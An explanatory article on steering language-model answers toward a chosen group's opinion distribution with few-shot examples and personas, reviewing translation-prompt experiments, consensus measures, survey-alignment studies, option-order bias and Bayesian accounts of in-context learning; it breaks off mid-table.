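# Few-shot prompts as a way to steer language-model answers toward a relevant consensus

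## What does it mean to steer a model toward a relevant consensus?

A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every piece that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Steering a model means changing those probabilities through the text a user supplies, without retraining. A common way is to put a few worked examples before the question. Researchers first used these examples on tasks with a right answer, such as translation. They now also use them on questions of opinion, to get the model to answer as a particular group would, like the adults of a country or the members of a profession.

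A model's probabilities are easiest to picture as shares of a group of people. *Learning to vary* (2025), a paper about teaching models to vary their next words as people do, includes a prompt that lists what 39 people wrote after "There are now rumblings that". Six wrote "are", four wrote "can", and eleven words appeared only once, including "tumble". No single continuation is correct, and a survey question works the same way. The answer distribution is the share of people, or of probability, that falls on each possible answer. A model has one for any question, just as a group does.

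In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is usually called a base model, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares it to a very sophisticated autocomplete. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the model first imitates example dialogues, and further stages then push it toward answers that people (or other AI systems) prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use.

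A prompt is the text a model receives to continue or answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the standard terms for prompts with and without examples. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several, which in 2020 usually meant 10 to 100, because no more would fit in the prompt. The examples don't change the model's weights and are just more text for it to continue from. "Few-shot" is now used more loosely. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to prompts with 100, 200 or 300 examples.

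Examples in a prompt can set a model's general manner of answering as well as its task. *The persona selection model* describes a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues got a base model to act as an assistant by starting the prompt with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant.

### Any person could be writing

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that a model's output is a distribution over "the ways any person could continue that prompt", rather than one person's response to a request. If the prompt is ambiguous, separate runs may continue it in incompatible ways, as if different writers had picked it up in different contexts. For example, if a user asks GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out the user's mistakes, it may do so, or it may write a comic dialogue in which the other speaker finds fault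 with everything and grows more and more exasperated, because a comedy could open with the same text.

So a prompt has to be consistent with the continuation the user wants and also inconsistent with the ones the user doesn't want. People tend to manage the former and forget the latter. Reynolds and McDonell called the design of such prompts prompt programming, and their worked case is a translation request. It starts as the instruction "Translate French to English:" and then, on the same line, a French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi" (roughly, "My body is a transformer of self"). The usual failure is more French. The sentence looks like part of an essay, after all, and an essay has a next sentence. They then tightened the prompt:

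1. A line break after the French sentence makes English more likely. But the passage for translation might run over several lines, so more French is still possible.
2. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further, since it limits the job to one sentence.
3. Quotation marks around the sentence mark where it ends. Even so, a French passage can contain quoted dialogue.
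4. Labels are the most reliable. The word "French" and a colon go before the sentence, and the next line holds only "English" and a colon. Almost any sensible continuation is now a translation.

Another prompt is a short piece of fiction that presents the French phrase and continues, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". This wording rules out a clumsy translation as well as an essay.

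The labels work partly because they are common in web text. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), bilingual snippets in training data often follow this pattern of language name, colon, sentence, and models come to associate it with translation. *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation* (Zhang, Haddow and Birch, 2023) compared six zero-shot wordings on GLM-130B, a base model for Chinese and English, using COMET, an automatic quality measure that can go below zero. The two labels scored best, at 38.8. The worst wording, which placed a request to translate from one language into the other after the sentence, scored −113.8. Adding the line break improved four of the six wordings, but it raised the worst only to −89.2 and made the labels slightly worse, so it is a weak fix on its own.

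The labels can also fail. *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, prompted with the labels but no examples, produced the wrong language in 45% of translations from English to German, compared with 2% from German to English. Presumably a model trained mostly on English text tends to drift toward English regardless of the label.

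Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the "any person" idea into a formula:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here *c* is the text so far, *u* is the continuation, and *z* is the writer, including their beliefs, mood and goals at the moment. The formula averages what each possible writer would put next, weighting each writer by how probable they are given the text so far.

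An example with invented numbers shows the effect of tightening a prompt. Suppose the bare French prompt leaves 60% of the weight on writers of language exercises, who follow it with English 95% of the time, and 40% on essayists, who do so 5% of the time. English then appears with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. If adding labels cuts the essayists' weight to 2%, the probability rises to about 0.93, even though each group follows French with English as often as before. A probabilistic theory describes how examples shift these weights. The formula is an idealisation, which Kang and colleagues defend for base models with plenty of representative training text. Instruction-tuned models fit it less well, because their training pushes them toward a single voice.

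### The GPT-3 translation scores

Reynolds and McDonell tested their view on one task, French-to-English translation, with sentences from a standard 2014 test set. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how much its words and phrases overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. They ran two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and the larger Curie.

| Prompt format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
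|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, scores from 2020 | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's, scores from 2020 | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's, scores from 2020 | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's, rerun in 2021 | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's, rerun in 2021 | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's, rerun in 2021 | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Two labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Two labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Two labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
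| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with two labels and no examples scored 33.3, while ten examples in OpenAI's format scored 27.9. Adding ten examples to the labelled prompt raised its score by 0.1. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples were not teaching GPT-3 to translate. A few sentence pairs can't teach French, so the model must already have the vocabulary and grammar, and the examples help it locate a task it has already learned. Brown and colleagues had left this open by using terms that cover both learning a task from the prompt and recognising one from training.

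The drop from 33.3 to 27.6 with a single example is odd. After looking at the outputs, Reynolds and McDonell attributed it to "semantic contamination", meaning that the example's content leaked into the answer as if the example and the new sentence belonged to one continuous story. With many examples, a continuous story becomes an implausible reading, because stories aren't written as lists of unrelated sentence pairs. They did not count how often the leak occurred.

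Later work supports the leak more than the drop in score. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) found that unrelated content in the prompt affected the output of every model it tested, especially instruction-tuned ones. But a first example usually helps translation. In *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (2022), it raised the English-to-German score of Google's PaLM from 63.9 to 69.1 on BLEURT, another automatic measure. Zhang and colleagues found that one example often did worse than none on small sets of 100 sentences, but raised the average BLEU score from 24.1 to 26.3 on the full test set, drawn from Wikipedia-related text. The drop on Curie seems more likely to reflect an unlucky example than a general pattern.

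The headline comparison is also less certain than it looks. *Cedille* (2022), a paper about a French language model, reports a zero-shot score of 27.2 for Curie in the same direction and on the same 2014 benchmark, with nearly the same labels ("French phrase" instead of "French"). That score would eliminate the whole advantage over the ten-example prompt, though the wording and perhaps other settings differed. On Babbage, the labels scored lower than ten examples, and only the master translator prompt scored higher. The best score in the table is OpenAI's own 38.3 with 64 examples, which Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun because their access was limited.

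OpenAI's zero-shot prompt was poor. Replacing it with two labels raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 33.3. OpenAI also changed the prompt's format when it added examples. Its zero-shot prompt was a question asking for the translation of a sentence, while its prompts with examples put an equals sign between each sentence and its translation. The largest GPT-3 scored 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with many, and some of the first increase may have come from the change in format.

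Other results give better evidence for "locating". Reynolds and McDonell noticed that in many zero-shot failures GPT-3 did not translate at all, but wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, as on a worksheet for a student to fill in. They predicted that zero-shot and many-shot scores would be close if such failures were excluded. Figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check, with one example rather than many. For English to German, zero-shot output scored 12.6 BLEU and one-shot output 25.0. Among outputs in the right language and without runaway repetition, the scores were 21.9 and 25.9. For English to Chinese, the gap likewise shrank from 11.4 points to 4.2. The sentences left in each comparison are different, so this is only approximate, but roughly two thirds of the benefit of an example came from getting the model to do the task at all.

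*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) gave GPT-3 its own zero-shot translations as examples, so the examples contained nothing the model couldn't already produce. The French-to-English score still rose from 25.5 to 31.8.

Assistants no longer need a prompting trick to translate a sentence. In 2022, writing "en" and "de" instead of the full language names lowered PaLM's translation score by 4.9 points with no examples and by 0.3 with ten, so examples had already made exact wording less important. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that, for mathematical reasoning, worked examples gave recent models little or no improvement over a zero-shot prompt. The point about ambiguity still applies, because a question of opinion stays ambiguous even when the model follows the instruction perfectly.

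### What counts as a consensus

An opinion from the wrong people is harder to spot than a translation in the wrong language, because it reads just as fluently as one from the right people. It is therefore necessary to specify in advance whose opinions the model should give, and the word "consensus" is too vague to do that.

People use "consensus" to mean the most common answer, the full distribution of answers, or a statement that everyone would accept. Suppose a town is deciding whether dogs may run off the lead in its park, and 45% of residents say never, 35% say always, and 20% say at fixed hours. The most common answer is "never", though most residents chose something else. The answer distribution is the full 45/35/20 split. A statement that all residents would accept might be "Dogs may run free before nine in the morning, inside a fenced area". Hardly anyone would have given that as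 their first choice, and counting the survey answers would not produce it. A prompt that gets a model to reproduce one of these kinds of consensus may do badly at the others.

Standards bodies officially define consensus in a way that is close to the acceptable statement. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013) defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition doesn't require unanimity, but it does require a process meant to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A model can draft a sentence about fenced areas in a second, but the residents still have to read and accept it.

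In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) recommend comparing models with groups by the whole distribution of answers rather than the average, because both have distributions. An average can also mislead about what people think. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can hide separate clusters of people with incompatible values, which is roughly the situation in the park. But Sorensen and colleagues admit that a model that matches a group's distribution will also reproduce the group's harmful views in proportion.

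Comparing distributions takes a measure of how far apart they are. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two answer distributions:

$$TV(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If a group splits 70/30 on a yes-or-no question and the model splits 90/10, each option is off by 0.2. The differences add up to 0.4, and half of that is a distance of 0.2, which means 20 people in every 100 would have to switch answers for the two to match. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 1. A model that always answered "never" about the dogs would give the town's most common answer every time but still be 0.55 away from the town's distribution.

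The measure ignores direction, so 50/50 is as far from 70/30 as 90/10 is. It also ignores the order of the options, so on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", shifting some responses to the neighbouring option counts as much as shifting them to the far end. The model's distribution can come from its token probabilities (the probabilities it assigns to the letters of the answer options) or from a verbalised distribution (the percentages it writes out when asked how the group would divide). The two can differ a good deal for the same model and question.

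### Relevant to whom

The numbers in the park example depend on having asked the town's residents. Dog owners, parents of small children, vets, or the people who look after the nesting birds would split differently. Somebody has to choose the target group, the people whose views the prompt should make the model reproduce, before "relevant" means anything. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI alignment in general, where the usual aim that AI systems should act on human values doesn't specify whose values. *Justice After Identity* lists some candidates, including average opinion, expert judgment, democratic consensus and the interests of the most vulnerable. These can conflict, and facts about the model can't settle which should take priority.

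The user has to choose the relevant group according to what they want to find out. A council that wants to know how a vote would go needs voters' views, while one that wants to know whether loose dogs disturb nesting birds needs ecologists' views. Asking the model which group is relevant doesn't settle the choice, because its answer also depends on which kind of writer the prompt has made likely. For example, a dog owners' forum and a bird protection society would name different groups.

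If a prompt doesn't name a group, the model's answers reflect whatever mixture of writers its training text and later training happen to favour, rather than a neutral public. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, but don't answer the question.

Once the user has chosen a group, there are two obvious ways to put it into the prompt. A persona prompt names the group and asks the model to answer as a member of it, while a few-shot prompt shows how the group answered other questions. As Kang and colleagues point out, a name or short description fits many different people, so two runs with the same description can produce speakers who disagree, without any error by the model. This is unwelcome when simulating one individual, but some disagreement between runs is appropriate when the user wants a group's answer distribution,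 provided it comes in the proportions the group would show.

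## Whose views does a model express, and how easily does a prompt move them?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested whose views language models express when the prompt names no group. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, in which the Pew Research Center asks thousands of Americans about topics such as guns, privacy and health. They put each question to nine models of the GPT-3 generation, recorded the token probabilities for the lettered options, and compared these with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

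Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so they used the Wasserstein distance instead. It counts how many steps along the scale people would have to move, on average, for two distributions to match. The score for one question is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance and *N* is the number of options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

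None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. The base models were closest to moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and people with lower incomes. Training on people's ratings of answers (human feedback) shifted OpenAI's models toward liberal, well-educated and wealthy people and made their overall match with the public worse. One of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval rate for Joe Biden was above 99%. A feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to the base models, so this kind of training doesn't always cause the shift.

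Every model represented certain groups badly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the workers who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT were 65 or over. That can't fully explain the problem, because the base models had no raters and represented the same groups badly. Describing a group in the prompt brought most models somewhat closer to that group's views, but by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained.

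### Newer measurements

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the same score to 66 countries and regions, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about politics, religion and ethics since 1981. Eight instruction-tuned models wrote out a percentage for each answer option. GPT-5 had the best average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored lowest for Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79) and highest for the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89); China was not among its best matches.

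These scores are less impressive than they look, because uninformed answers can also score high. If a group splits 45/35/15/5 over four ordered options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.77, and so does a model that always picks the second option. In that example, the gap between the scores for the United States and Egypt would be nearly half the gap between an uninformed score and a perfect one.

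Some countries are harder to match than others because opinion there is unusual. Liu and colleagues accounted for this by measuring how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as that average did. It did better than the average for some developed countries and worse for most of the rest.

Even the prompts without steering included five examples to show the output format, so they weren't strictly zero-shot. Varying the number of examples or the percentages in them left the pattern of country scores almost the same, so the examples probably didn't create it. The language of the prompt mattered more. Asking in Chinese raised the average score for China from 0.81 to 0.84, and asking in German raised Germany's from 0.84 to 0.86.

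People more often ask a model for advice than for survey answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users in ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same country, with the largest gap, 1.85, for Nigeria. For Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than survey answers, perhaps because the models reproduce an old picture of Japanese society. All three models were also cautious about challenging a manager, so how individualist the advice is depends on the topic as well as the country.

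The direction of these gaps is more believable than their size. Each comparison uses a single survey question, sometimes only loosely related to the dilemma, and a score of 3 for advice may not mean the same as a 3 on the survey. Most of the prompts also stated the user's country, so the gaps remained even when the models had a chance to adapt to it.

A model's survey answers may not predict its answers in other formats. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, cites a comparison of questionnaire answers with free-text responses to concrete situations. Within the same model, the two were almost uncorrelated, with a median rank correlation of 0.04.

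### The order of the options

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) raised the more basic objection that the answers may have little to do with opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. All the models favoured the option labelled "A", and many of the smaller ones almost always chose it. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could change GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female.

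The standard remedy is to ask each question with the options in every order and average the results. If a model picks option "A" 70% of the time regardless of its content, it answers "yes" 70% of the time when "yes" comes first and 30% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. Averaging would not remove a real preference for one answer, but the base models had almost none. Their averaged answers were close to an even split on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which nearly everyone in the census data answers no.

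A model that splits its answers evenly will seem to best represent whichever groups are most evenly divided, even if its answers contain no information about any group. If it answers 50/50, its total variation distance is 0 from a group that splits 50/50 and 0.4 from a group that splits 90/10. In the Pew polls, the most evenly divided groups by income, ideology and religion were lower-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that base models had seemed to represent best. People aged 65 or over and widowed people were the furthest from an even split within the age and marital status categories.

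This is a serious problem for the 2023 findings on base models. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they reordered the options, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a model that splits its answers evenly will look most like divided groups in any order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal and wealthy people after feedback training could also be an artefact, though their evidence for this is thinner. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Census questions are a harsh test because they ask for facts about a life the model doesn't have, but on the Pew and World Values Survey questions too, models appeared to match a group better when its answers were more evenly split.

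Later researchers often reorder the answer options as part of their method to reduce order bias. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved the average answer of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and so used the reversed scale for half of all samples. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that shuffles or reverses the options automatically. According to Didenko and colleagues, telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias. They consider reordering the only workable fix for commercial models that return text without token probabilities. Reordering doubles the number of queries for a question with two options.

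Newer models still show the bias, though unevenly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the scale, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions (0.114). *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in six models, but gpt-5-mini moved by up to 23.3 percentage points toward the last option on yes-or-no questions. In another question format it leaned toward the first option, so a correction for one format can't be assumed to work for another.

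Rankings are more stable than percentages when the prompt changes. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's country scores correlated at 0.97 or higher with the original ones. Didenko and colleagues found that twenty models kept roughly the same order on their value scales when the topic or role changed, as did the eleven of them also tested in Russian and with a second sampling setting. The scores themselves could still move by more than 20% of the scale. A statement like "this model is closer to American than to Egyptian opinion" is therefore fairly safe, but an estimate like "62% of Egyptians would agree" is not if it comes from one prompt with one order of options.

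### One-sided arguments

Option order changes answers by accident, but *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) changed them deliberately by placing arguments for one side before the question. The test used 30 contested historical, political and religious questions, each with three to seven arguments, for a total of 132. Each argument was one plain sentence without rhetoric.

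The arguments appeared either as a block of text or as a dialogue in which the model had supposedly already agreed with each one. The model then had to answer "yes" or "no", or "I agree" or "I disagree". Each model answered every question 50 times, and the majority counted as its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which that answer agreed with the arguments.

| Model | Answer form | No arguments | Dialogue | Block |
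|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes/no | 13.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Agree/disagree | 3.3 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes/no | 10.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Agree/disagree | 3.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes/no | 16.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agree/disagree | 3.3 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes/no | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Agree/disagree | 3.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
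| Gemma 3 4B | Yes/no | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Agree/disagree | 0.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |

Support rose in every row, by between 3 and 53 points. The dialogue is close to a few-shot prompt in which every example has the same answer, but gpt-oss-120b mostly didn't repeat that answer in the yes/no form, where support rose by only 3 points. The wording of the question could also cancel the effect. No model ever moved to "yes" when the prompt stated the view and asked the model to confirm it with a yes or no ("This is something bad. Right?").

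As a control, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for a different question. Support generally fell, and for Llama 3.3 70B with arguments in a block, the whole gain disappeared. This suggests that the gain in that case came mostly from the content of the arguments rather than from a general tendency to go along with an insistent prompt. The percentages are coarse, though, because each of the 30 questions accounts for 3.3 points, and a change from 24 to 26 supporting answers out of 50 can change how a question is counted.

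### Personas that take a side

Changing the model's instructions can move answers further than this. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translated them from English into seven languages. Eleven models responded in free text, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The models answered without a persona, then as a "staunch defender" of individual rights, then as a staunch defender of government authority.

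In English, the average difference between the two personas was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Because the personas give opposite instructions, the shift from a model's default answer is smaller than 3.10 in at least one direction. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least and scored only 2.4 as a defender of government authority. Gemma 3 27B moved most and scored close to 5 with the same persona, even though its default score of 2.27 was among the lowest of all the models, so a cautious default doesn't show that a model will be hard to steer.

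The average difference between personas was larger in English than in Romanian or Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, with its smallest difference in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may carry over imperfectly to other languages. Translating the scenarios also changed answers when the prompt contained no persona. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

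The ratings are rough. Two human raters gave the same score to only 56% of sampled responses, though their scores were within one point of each other on 95%. Rating errors are far too small to explain a three-point gap, but they could explain small differences between models.

### Drift over a long conversation

Some prompts change a model's answers without anyone intending it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after another task. In one set of tests, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. In another, a model read long political texts or researched a topic on the web. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model switched sides.

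| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

The debate figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The safety questions were all ones where one model initially accepted a request and the other refused it. The two halves of the table also cover different questions, so the difference between arguing and reading doesn't fully explain GPT-5's drop from 54.7% to 13.5%. For GPT-5, random variation explains little of the reading result, since its answers to the same political questions changed only 1.7% of the time after web research.

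In debate and persuasion, models made most changes to their stated views in the early rounds, while their choices of action, such as which tool to use for a task, kept shifting as the conversation went on. When models read political texts, their answers generally moved in the political direction of the text. Conservative texts produced larger shifts, probably because the models started out more progressive and had more room to move that way. Longer conservative texts usually produced larger shifts, up to the longest tested, about 80,000 tokens. Progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all.

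Geng and colleagues then blanked out the sentences most closely related to the survey topics, which should have reduced the shift if the models were responding to particular arguments. For Grok 4 and conservative texts, the shift was 90% with the full text and stayed between 83% and 90% with up to 200 sentences removed. With one-sided arguments, by contrast, swapping the content removed much of the effect. The two results could both be right, because a few sentences about one question give the model little to go on except their content, whereas a whole book by a conservative makes a conservative writer a more likely source of the answers that follow, even on topics the book never discusses. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment covered only ten topics and six texts.

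### Moving toward a group or toward the prompt

In all three experiments, the answers tended to move toward the position promoted in the prompt. This shows how easily a prompt can steer a model, but not that the model can accurately report any group's views. No survey records what "staunch defenders of government authority" believe about each scenario, and the persona largely determines the answer. Someone who wants the views of Jordanians needs the answers to move toward what Jordanians actually said.

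Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the two kinds of movement separately, on 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries. The size of the shift is the distance between a model's answer with the country in the prompt and its ordinary answer in English. The gain is how much closer the new answer is to the country's survey results:

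$$\text{gain} = d(\text{ordinary answer}, \text{survey}) - d(\text{new answer}, \text{survey})$$

A negative gain means the prompt moved the answer further away. In each prompt, the user said they were from the country, asked the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. Each cell below gives the shift, then the gain.

| Model | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
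|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.261 / 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.209 / 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.238 / 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.169 / −0.007 | 0.216 / 0.020 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

The gain can never be larger than the shift, because an answer that moves by 0.26 can get at most 0.26 closer. GPT-5.4 achieved a little over a quarter of the maximum gain when predicting, and about 4% of it when the user only mentioned their country. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers shifted by 0.209 when predicting, for a gain of 0.019. These figures somewhat understate how well the models did, since each gave a single answer, which can't exactly match a divided population. But they show that a large shift is poor evidence of accuracy.

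Asking for a prediction worked better than assigning a persona in all 13 countries for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen, and in only 7 for Claude. The largest gains were on questions about religion, and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, where opinion differs from the models' ordinary answers in well-known ways. Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its ordinary answers. About a quarter of the answers improved and 40% got worse, often on questions about trust, corruption and government. GPT-5.4 also made errors on trust in institutions, predicting far more of it in India than Indians reported and missing the unusually high level reported in China.

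## Why do examples in a prompt change the answers?

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so they can only draw on what it learned in training. The most developed explanation treats them as evidence of what kind of text the model is continuing. Training text contains many recurring patterns, such as encyclopedia biographies, phrase books, or the survey answers of religious people. To predict a document well, a model has to infer from the first few lines which pattern the rest will follow. The examples in a few-shot prompt serve as those first lines, each making some patterns more plausible and others less. The answer is an average over the patterns that remain plausible.

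Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each example raises the probability that the model is continuing the target group's answers. Suppose that probability starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The first example shows an answer that 70% of the group would give but only 20% of other writers would. That answer is 3.5 times as likely to come from the group, so the odds rise to 3.5 to 19, or about 16%. A second example of the same strength raises the probability to 39%, and a third to 69%. If 55% of the group and 45% of other writers would give the answer, it takes 15 such examples in a row to raise the probability from 5% to above 50%. On this account, an example can be accurate about a group and still barely change the probability, because nearly everyone else would have answered the same way.

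Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the idea into a formula:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

A concept here is a hidden pattern that governs a whole document. The formula is the same weighted average that Kang and colleagues use, with concepts in place of writers, so each concept is weighted by its probability given the prompt.

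Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and the two examples fit that pattern.

But no biography goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". A list of separate examples is unlikely text under any concept, and the transitions between examples could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the most likely output still becomes correct as the number of examples grows, as long as each example carries more information about the concept than the transitions obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text per transition. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training text perfectly and that the concept occurs in that text.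 It also covers only the most likely answer, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a group's whole answer distribution.

### A test on artificial text

Nobody can list the concepts in GPT-3's training text, so Xie and colleagues generated their own training text from five known concepts. Each concept was a set of probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. The text consisted of 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained small models on it from scratch, then gave the models prompts with 0 to 64 examples.

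Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 of the longest examples and a vocabulary of 50 symbols, a 4-layer transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) got 60% right and a 16-layer one got 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of network, got 96%.

Examples didn't help when the training text came from only one concept, or when the prompt came from a concept that was absent from training. They also didn't help when the training text was random but contained every possible transition, so it isn't enough for a model to have seen every transition. If large models work the same way, examples can't steer them toward a group whose way of answering never appeared in the training text. That is very uncertain, since a real model may be able to build an unfamiliar pattern out of familiar parts.

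The small models also had some of the same problems as large ones. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, a few examples did worse than none, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar list format interferes at first. This effect might also have contributed to the drop that Reynolds and McDonell saw when they added one example to a translation prompt.

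### How many examples it takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a curve that can be compared with a model's answers. Let *p* be the probability of the target pattern after *N* examples that all fit it. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + g\,N^{1-a}$$

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The prior log-odds *b* is its value before any examples are given, and *g* is the strength of the evidence. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. In practice later examples add less because they partly repeat earlier ones, and *a* is the discount for this repetition.

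With the same starting point of 5%, *b* is −2.94. If we use the made-up values *g* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the target pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 1 | −1.94 | 13% |
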